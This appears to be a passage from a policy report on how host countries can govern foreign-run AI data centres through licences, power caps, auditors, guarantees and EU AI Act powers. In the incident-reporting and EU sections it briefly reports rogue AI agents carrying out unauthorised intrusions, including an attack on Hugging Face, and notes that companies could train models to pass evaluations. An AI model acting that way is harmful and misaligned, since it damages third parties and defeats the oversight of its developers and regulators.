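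AI fits neither rule well. A cable carries messages, but an AI system may analyse drone footage and suggest bombing targets. A host could argue that this is an ordinary commercial service, available to everyone. The other side would answer that the service adds directly to the enemy's military strength. The second argument is more convincing when the computing supports ongoing operations, although no court has decided the point.

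Under a modern manual on air and missile warfare, the injured side may use the force needed to end a serious violation if the neutral state cannot or will not stop it and there is no feasible and timely alternative. The UN Charter allows force only in narrower circumstances, chiefly self-defence. *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026) discusses the view that the Charter has displaced compulsory neutrality altogether. Even if it has not, an unconfirmed report of a cloud contract would not justify a missile strike.

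Before the war, the UAE promised not to let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters for hostile action against Iran. It could hardly show that it was keeping that promise in a data hall its officials could not enter. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that armies may depend on data centres in neutral countries far from the fighting, which could tempt their enemies to widen the war.

A host that knowingly helps another state break international law may also share responsibility for the breach. Kudrin explains that shared responsibility requires actual knowledge and a meaningful contribution, so supplying electricity to a site the host believes to be civilian would not be enough. Knowing what the site does can therefore increase the host's legal exposure. If its inspectors discover that the site is helping to plan unlawful attacks, the host must stop supporting that work or risk becoming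 an accomplice.

### Would the host's allies defend the site?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that the more foreign government systems a country hosts, the more likely it is to be drawn into its guests' conflicts. It adds that hosts cannot assume existing defence guarantees will cover foreign data or systems on their territory. The response to an attack may be especially unclear when the host and its guest belong to different alliances.

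The warning applies more to cyberattacks than to missiles. A missile that hit Monaco's server room would land in Luxembourg, a NATO member, and NATO's promise of collective defence covers armed attacks on its members' territory in Europe. If hackers wiped Monaco's data without harming anything that belonged to Luxembourg, the allies could reasonably disagree about whether anyone had attacked Luxembourg. Monaco is not a NATO member, so it could not invoke the promise itself. The institute recommends that hosting agreements settle in advance who must protect the site, how the two governments will respond to an attack, and what help each owes the other.

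## What can a host do when it has no right to inspect?

A host with no right to inspect a foreign-operated data centre still decides whether to permit its construction, and usually controls its electricity supply and outside network cables. It can use those powers to set conditions, obtain reports and punish breaches. Without entering the building, it can also regulate the company whose AI models run there, as the European Union has begun to do.

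### Conditions before approval

The host can refuse the site without anyone's consent, unless it has promised market access in a trade or investment treaty. If it refuses, it loses the investment, and the operator may build in a neighbouring country, from which a misused model could still harm the host. Once the host has approved a site and the operator has spent its money, an investment treaty may let the operator claim compensation for harsh new conditions. The host should therefore put every power it may need into the first licence.

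The host can also cap the site's electricity in the grid connection agreement, which the operator must sign to get any power. The electricity company installs transformers and breakers that cannot carry more than the agreed load, and the agreement also limits on-site generators. The cap reduces the host's revenue somewhat and limits the operator's room to grow. It also becomes less effective over time, because chips that do twice as much work per watt double the site's computing power with the same electricity. A host concerned about computing power rather than its grid should also limit the number and type of accelerators.

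Planning law lets the host keep the site away from military bases without the home state's consent. This rules out some good locations, since bases and data centres both need high-capacity power lines. Distance lowers the risk that a strike on a base hits the data centre, but it doesn't help if an army rents the accelerators, because the military work can make the building itself a target. The host therefore also needs to restrict what the data centre is used for.

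A use restriction works best as a short list of what the site may do, such as answering users' requests and training models below a stated size. The operator accepts the list in its licence, and a treaty can commit the home state to it. The site will lose some business, since some customers will want work that isn't on the list. The restriction fails if the host can't tell what the machines are doing, so it depends on the reporting and audit terms.

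The host should also insist on a right of entry for emergencies that the terms define in advance. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg leaves it unclear whether a cyberattack counts. A better clause would name fire, flooding, electrical danger and a continuing attack on other computers, and set out what officials may do in each case. For example, they could force doors and cut the power in a fire, or disconnect the outside cables in a cyberattack, which may not require them to enter the halls. If the site is inviolable, the home state must agree to this clause. Police who wanted to look around could invent an emergency, so the host should have to report each entry and pay compensation if the emergency was false.

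### Reports, auditors and joint commissions

Once the site is running, the operator can send the host regular declarations of its accelerators, customers and large computing jobs. The host needs a law or licence term to require this. Under a treaty like Estonia's, it would also need the home state's consent, because the records might count as protected archives. Declarations cost little to collect, but the host has to rely on what the operator reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that raises a similar problem with Europe's rules for AI developers. The letter argues that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own statements, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing they used. A host can compare the declared total with its electricity meter. It should also make false declarations a separate offence, so that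 it can punish the operator without proving what the machines computed.

Incident notice has proved difficult in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their agents' intrusions before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But by November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission received reports but had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

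The attack on Hugging Face supports her last point, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. A deadline that starts when the operator discovers an incident does nothing about slow discovery. The host could also require the operator to keep logs of outgoing connections for a year, and to search them within 24 hours whenever a victim supplies a time and an internet address. Storing the logs costs money, and customers may object to them. An anonymous reporting channel for staff would help reveal incidents that managers prefer to hide. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the EU's version, a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

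An auditor acceptable to both governments can examine what the host may not. Each government could propose five firms and strike names from the other's list, and a neutral body could choose the auditor if no names were left. The operator must consent to the visits, and its contracts with customers must allow them. The auditor's fees should go through a fund that both governments control, so that the auditor doesn't depend on the operator for next year's work.

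The EU's rules for outside experts who test AI models include a useful check on independence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must look at an expert's ownership, management and contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may submit written concerns about an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, had asked for a formal right to object in its comments on the draft, arguing that a company may know of an expert's ties to a competitor that the regulator has missed. That is a fair point, and allowing each side to reject a few experts would address it without letting the operator reject everyone.

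A joint commission gives the two governments a place to discuss the auditor's reports. The World Economic Forum's framework proposes such a body but doesn't settle its powers. The most important rule is the one for tied votes, because without it the home state can block every finding by voting against it. The terms could make the auditor's finding stand unless a majority overturns it within 15 days. Many governments would refuse those terms because the home state could lose.

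If the supplier state already checks the site, the host can ask for the results. The supplier state may refuse to release its reports, but the operator can give the host copies of whatever it files abroad, unless its export licence forbids this. The host spends almost nothing to get these copies. But they are written to meet the supplier state's requirements, so they may show that no Chinese company rents the machines while leaving out a customer who breaks the host's rules.

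### Operators as record-keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI through the companies that supply computing. These companies would secure the machines, keep records of who uses them, verify customers' identities and certain facts about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. The paper compares them with banks, which keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering.

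The proposal is attractive to a host because the operator already has much of the information from billing its customers and measuring how they use the hardware. Heim and colleagues expect the operator to be able to tell from such data whether a job is a large training run or a service for users, and how much computing it used. The operator cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also warn that customers may disguise their jobs, and that AI work may move to countries with weaker rules.

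The scheme works less well when the operator is also the AI developer. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use too, but the company would then be reporting on itself. In a building like YTL's in Johor, the host would also have to place the reporting duty on the tenant rather than the landlord, because the tenant holds the customer records and the landlord sees little more than the electricity use.

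Heim and colleagues built their main example on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Richardson and colleagues have since taken up the idea in their survey of data centres outside the United States. They argued that the United States could use American operators to regulate computing abroad, but would probably have to negotiate such claims with the host countries. A host can use those negotiations to ask for the same records, since the operator would be compiling them anyway.

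### Sanctions when the operator breaks the terms

A penalty deters an operator only if it outweighs the likely gain. If *G* is what the operator gains from a breach and *q* is the chance that the host detects it, the penalty *F* must satisfy

*F* > *G* / *q*

A 100-megawatt site has about 41,700 accelerators, according to the earlier estimate from its electricity use. If each rents for $3 an hour, the site earns about $3 million a day, and a forbidden job that fills it for 60 days brings in $180 million. If the host detects half of such breaches, the penalty must exceed $360 million to deter the operator. The EU can fine AI developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an operator with no other income than this site, 3% would be about $33 million. Suspending the site would cost the operator $3 million a day, which would exceed that fine after 11 days.

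| Measure | Consent it needs | Cost to the host | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising fines | Operator's licence or host law | Little | Operator treats them as a business expense or refuses to pay from abroad |
| Less electricity | Connection agreement; treaty if the site is inviolable | Lost sales of power; harm to other customers | Operator keeps the forbidden job and drops the others |
| Slower outside network | Licence; treaty if it protects communications | Slower services for local users | Job continues inside; someone carries the data out |
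| Suspension | Licence | Lost tax; interrupted services | Host depends on the site too much to use it |
| Arbitration | Both sides, in advance | Legal fees and delay | Ruling comes after the harm |
| Termination | Licence or treaty | Loss of the site | Operator removes the evidence before it leaves |

Reducing the electricity slows a job but does not necessarily stop it. At 20 megawatts, the site could run about 8,300 accelerators. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes four weeks at full power, would take about four and a half months. The host should lower the power limit over several hours so that the operator can shut machines down safely.

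A host can limit the site's network speed to make it difficult to send a model abroad while most text services continue. At 10 megabits a second, transferring a model with a trillion weights would take about nine days, instead of 80 seconds over a fast connection. The same slow connection could still carry around 36 million written answers a day. The limit would not stop an engineer from carrying the model out on a storage drive.

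Ordinary arbitration is too slow for these decisions. Many commercial arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator, who can issue a provisional order within about two weeks, and a treaty could create the same post. The operator would want the host's restrictions lifted until the arbitrator decides. The host should resist that, because a forbidden job might finish in the meantime.

### Insurance, guarantees and liability

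Financial terms help in all these cases because they give the host money without requiring it to enter the site or win a case in a foreign court. The most useful is an on-demand bank guarantee, under which a bank pays the host a fixed sum when the host presents a specified document, such as the auditor's finding of a breach. The operator has to agree to the guarantee and pays the bank's fee, which it will probably pass on to customers. The guarantee fails if sanctions block the payment, so the bank should be in a country that neither government controls.

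Insurance covers accidents better than misconduct. An insurer that may have to pay for a fire that spreads to neighbouring property has a reason to send engineers to check the sprinklers, which gives the host some indirect assurance about a building it cannot inspect. But policies commonly exclude war and deliberate wrongdoing. The host should set a minimum amount of cover and ask to see the exclusions.

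Liability terms determine who pays when insurance doesn't. The host can require the operator to compensate it for harm that starts at the site, even if the operator wasn't careless, and can ask the parent company to guarantee the debt. Otherwise, a local subsidiary that leases its machines and owns little else could go bankrupt and leave the host with the bill. The Tony Blair Institute recommends testing such arrangements in joint exercises that simulate sanctions and armed conflict.

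### Can a hospital depend on a site that the host can switch off?

Operators object that a site is unfit for critical work if the host can cut it off. Cutting the power to stop one forbidden job would also stop the hospital records systems and bank payments running in the same hall. A foreign government that used the site would also fear that the host might threaten to switch it off during an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing or visas. Customers that run essential services may choose another country.

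Hosts reply that they can't enforce an operator's promise without these powers to interrupt the site. They aren't allowed to inspect the workload or seize the machines, and an operator with its money abroad can ignore a fine.

The host's argument seems stronger for training, which can usually pause and restart from a saved copy, while the operators' argument is stronger for services that people need continuously, so the terms can treat the two differently. Critical services could have their own hall and power supply, and the host would promise not to cut that supply unless lives were in danger. In return, the operator would accept slow connections between the machines in that hall, which would make it a poor place to train a large model.

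Operators also overstate what they lose by agreeing to a shutdown clause. The host can physically cut the power regardless of the contract, and a clause with notice periods and compensation makes an arbitrary shutdown less likely. A hospital that relies on the data centre needs a backup elsewhere anyway, because a fire could also shut the centre down. The World Economic Forum recommends regular drills in which services switch to another site, along with documented plans for moving out.

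### Regulating the model and leaving the building closed

The EU instead gets its leverage from its market. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they keep their computers. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate and fine these companies. A company that refuses to cooperate may also lose its European customers.

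Before August, the EU had to rely on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

The AI Office can now begin with a formal request for documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk on a European scale. The office first consults a board of member states, and it may discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company. The Commission can then demand access to the model, giving its reasons and a deadline, and can appoint outside experts to test it.

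Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, that access can include the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while testing it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. In practice, access to infrastructure probably means logging in to the servers. An EU regulation could not by itself authorise European officials to enter a data centre in Johor, because entry would need Malaysia's consent. But the company could let them test a model hosted there remotely from Brussels.

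CCIA Europe called the draft's access powers unlimited and disproportionate, and argued that the Commission should look inside a model only as a last resort. It also objected to the power to impose urgent restrictions on general-purpose models, arguing that the Act allows them only for AI systems. The final regulation kept both powers but raised the minimum time for answering the Commission's preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

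The association's best objection concerned logs. The Commission may require a company to stop logging what testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, since a company that saw the questions could train its model to pass. But the logs would also reveal an intruder using a tester's stolen password. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments instead, and the Commission is building its own secure ones, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

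The AI Office has started by requesting information, and its stronger powers appear to be untested. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

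The most serious gap for a host is unreleased models. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A secret training run might therefore fall outside the Act until it caused harm. The Act also excludes AI systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A site that served only the home state's army could therefore escape it. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

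Smaller hosts would also struggle to copy the EU. A company would lose far more by leaving Europe than by leaving Malaysia, and a company that runs a site in Johor for customers in China may sell nothing in Malaysia. Even the EU faces political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under another law, Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price". Regulating the model also doesn't address fires, noise or the power grid, so a host would still need its ordinary rules for the building.

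### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or projects. It would check whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The International Civil Aviation Organization already does similar checks, auditing how well each government supervises its airlines.

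Such a system would give the host a reason to refuse if a home state asked it, in negotiations, to give up inspections. A host that had promised never to inspect a large AI site might fail certification and lose its supply of chips, so the operator would also want the host to pass. However, the host would need competent regulators and would have to let an outside body judge them.

The import ban looks difficult to enforce, because officials cannot tell from a car which AI model helped to design it. Controls on chips are more practical, since officials can count chips and a few companies make the best ones. But the United States controls most of that supply, so it could largely decide what certification was worth. A country could also use the standards to shut out competitors.

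Governments have not created the organisation. The EU is still seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which the open letter asks EU leaders to support. A host negotiating now can't rely on either. Its agreement could require both governments to reopen the terms if an international certification system begins.

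### A worked set of terms for a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a foreign cloud company wants to run a 100-megawatt site, and the host has agreed in a treaty with the company's home state to keep host officials out of the server halls. The figures below are illustrative and follow from the calculations above.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Power and hardware | 100 megawatts including generators; at most 42,000 accelerators of listed types |
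| Critical hall | 10 megawatts on a separate supply, with slow internal connections and no training |
| Uses | No military customers; training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations need a licence |
| Emergency entry | Immediate for fire, flood or electrical danger; no copying of data |
| Reports | Weekly list of jobs; incident notice within 24 hours; copies of filings to the supplier state |
| Auditor | Chosen by striking names; enters on 24 hours' notice; reports within ten days |
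| Joint commission | Two members from each government; auditor's finding stands unless a majority overturns it in 15 days |
| Limits during an audit | Main halls may send out 10 megabits a second; 20 megawatts if the operator refuses the auditor |
| Penalties | Daily fines for late reports; for an unlicensed run, 90 days' suspension of the main halls and a $100 million guarantee |
| Disputes | Emergency arbitrator within 14 days; limits stay in force unless the arbitrator lifts them |
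| Termination | 180 days' notice, with the halls closed to the host until the operator has left |
| Insurance | $500 million of cover for harm to others |

The main halls use 90 of the 100 megawatts and earn about $2.7 million a day, so the suspension and the guarantee together would cost the operator up to $343 million. A forbidden job that filled those halls for 60 days would bring in about $162 million. If the host again detects half of such breaches, the penalty must exceed $324 million, and the maximum under these terms is slightly higher.

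#### A suspected training run

In one week the electricity meter shows the site at full load, or about 7 million accelerator-hours. The operator's list accounts for 4 million of them. Idle accelerators draw much less power, so the accelerators were probably also busy for the other 3 million. In that time they could have done about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the licence limit.

The host asks for an explanation and slows the outgoing network connection. The operator replies that a customer was running confidential jobs. The auditor enters the next day, reads the machines' job records, compares them with the power used in each hall and interviews engineers in private. The auditor can probably tell whether thousands of accelerators worked together on one training run, though not what the model was for. If the auditor finds a breach and the joint commission doesn't overturn the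 finding, the suspension begins and the bank pays. If the auditor finds none, the host should compensate the operator for lost business, which gives the host a reason not to act on weak suspicions.

The terms provide a penalty for this run but might not prevent it. An operator using the whole site could pass the limit in under three days and transfer the model out before the host read the weekly list. A host that cared most about prevention would keep the network limit on the training halls permanently and approve large transfers one at a time. Operators would dislike that, because they also move large files for ordinary reasons.

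#### A fire

Suppose a battery catches fire beside a closed hall at two in the morning. Firefighters enter at once without needing permission, cut the power to that building and force two doors. The operator's night staff go with them if it is safe. Critical services switch to a backup site abroad, which the operator must test twice a year. The test is worth the expense, since the Tony Blair Institute cites a fire at a government data centre in South Korea that disrupted services and destroyed a significant amount of data.

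Access is harder to arrange after a fire, because damaged drives may still hold customers' data and the host's investigators need the battery and wiring to find the cause. Both sides could seal the hall, then let the investigators remove electrical parts while the operator removes the drives. If a firefighter noticed racks not shown on the declared plan, the host could ask the auditor to look at them but could not search them itself.

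#### A diplomatic rupture

If the two governments break off diplomatic relations, the home state might withdraw its members from the joint commission and order the company to stop reporting. Under the general law of treaties, the break would not by itself end the agreement. The terms should let the commission act with its remaining members, so that the home state can't disable it by leaving, and let a neutral country appoint replacements, so that the host doesn't control every vote.

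The company now faces contradictory orders. If it obeys its home state and refuses the auditor, the host can reduce the main halls to 20 megawatts while the critical hall keeps running. The guarantee remains payable only if the terms treat that refusal as a breach and let the bank pay once the auditor certifies that it was turned away. The host can then give 180 days' notice and must guard the halls without entering them.

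The home state can act faster by ordering the company to erase the machines remotely and stop serving the host's hospitals that night. No clause in the agreement can physically prevent this. To protect its critical services, the host needs a backup owned by a company that the home state cannot order to switch it off.
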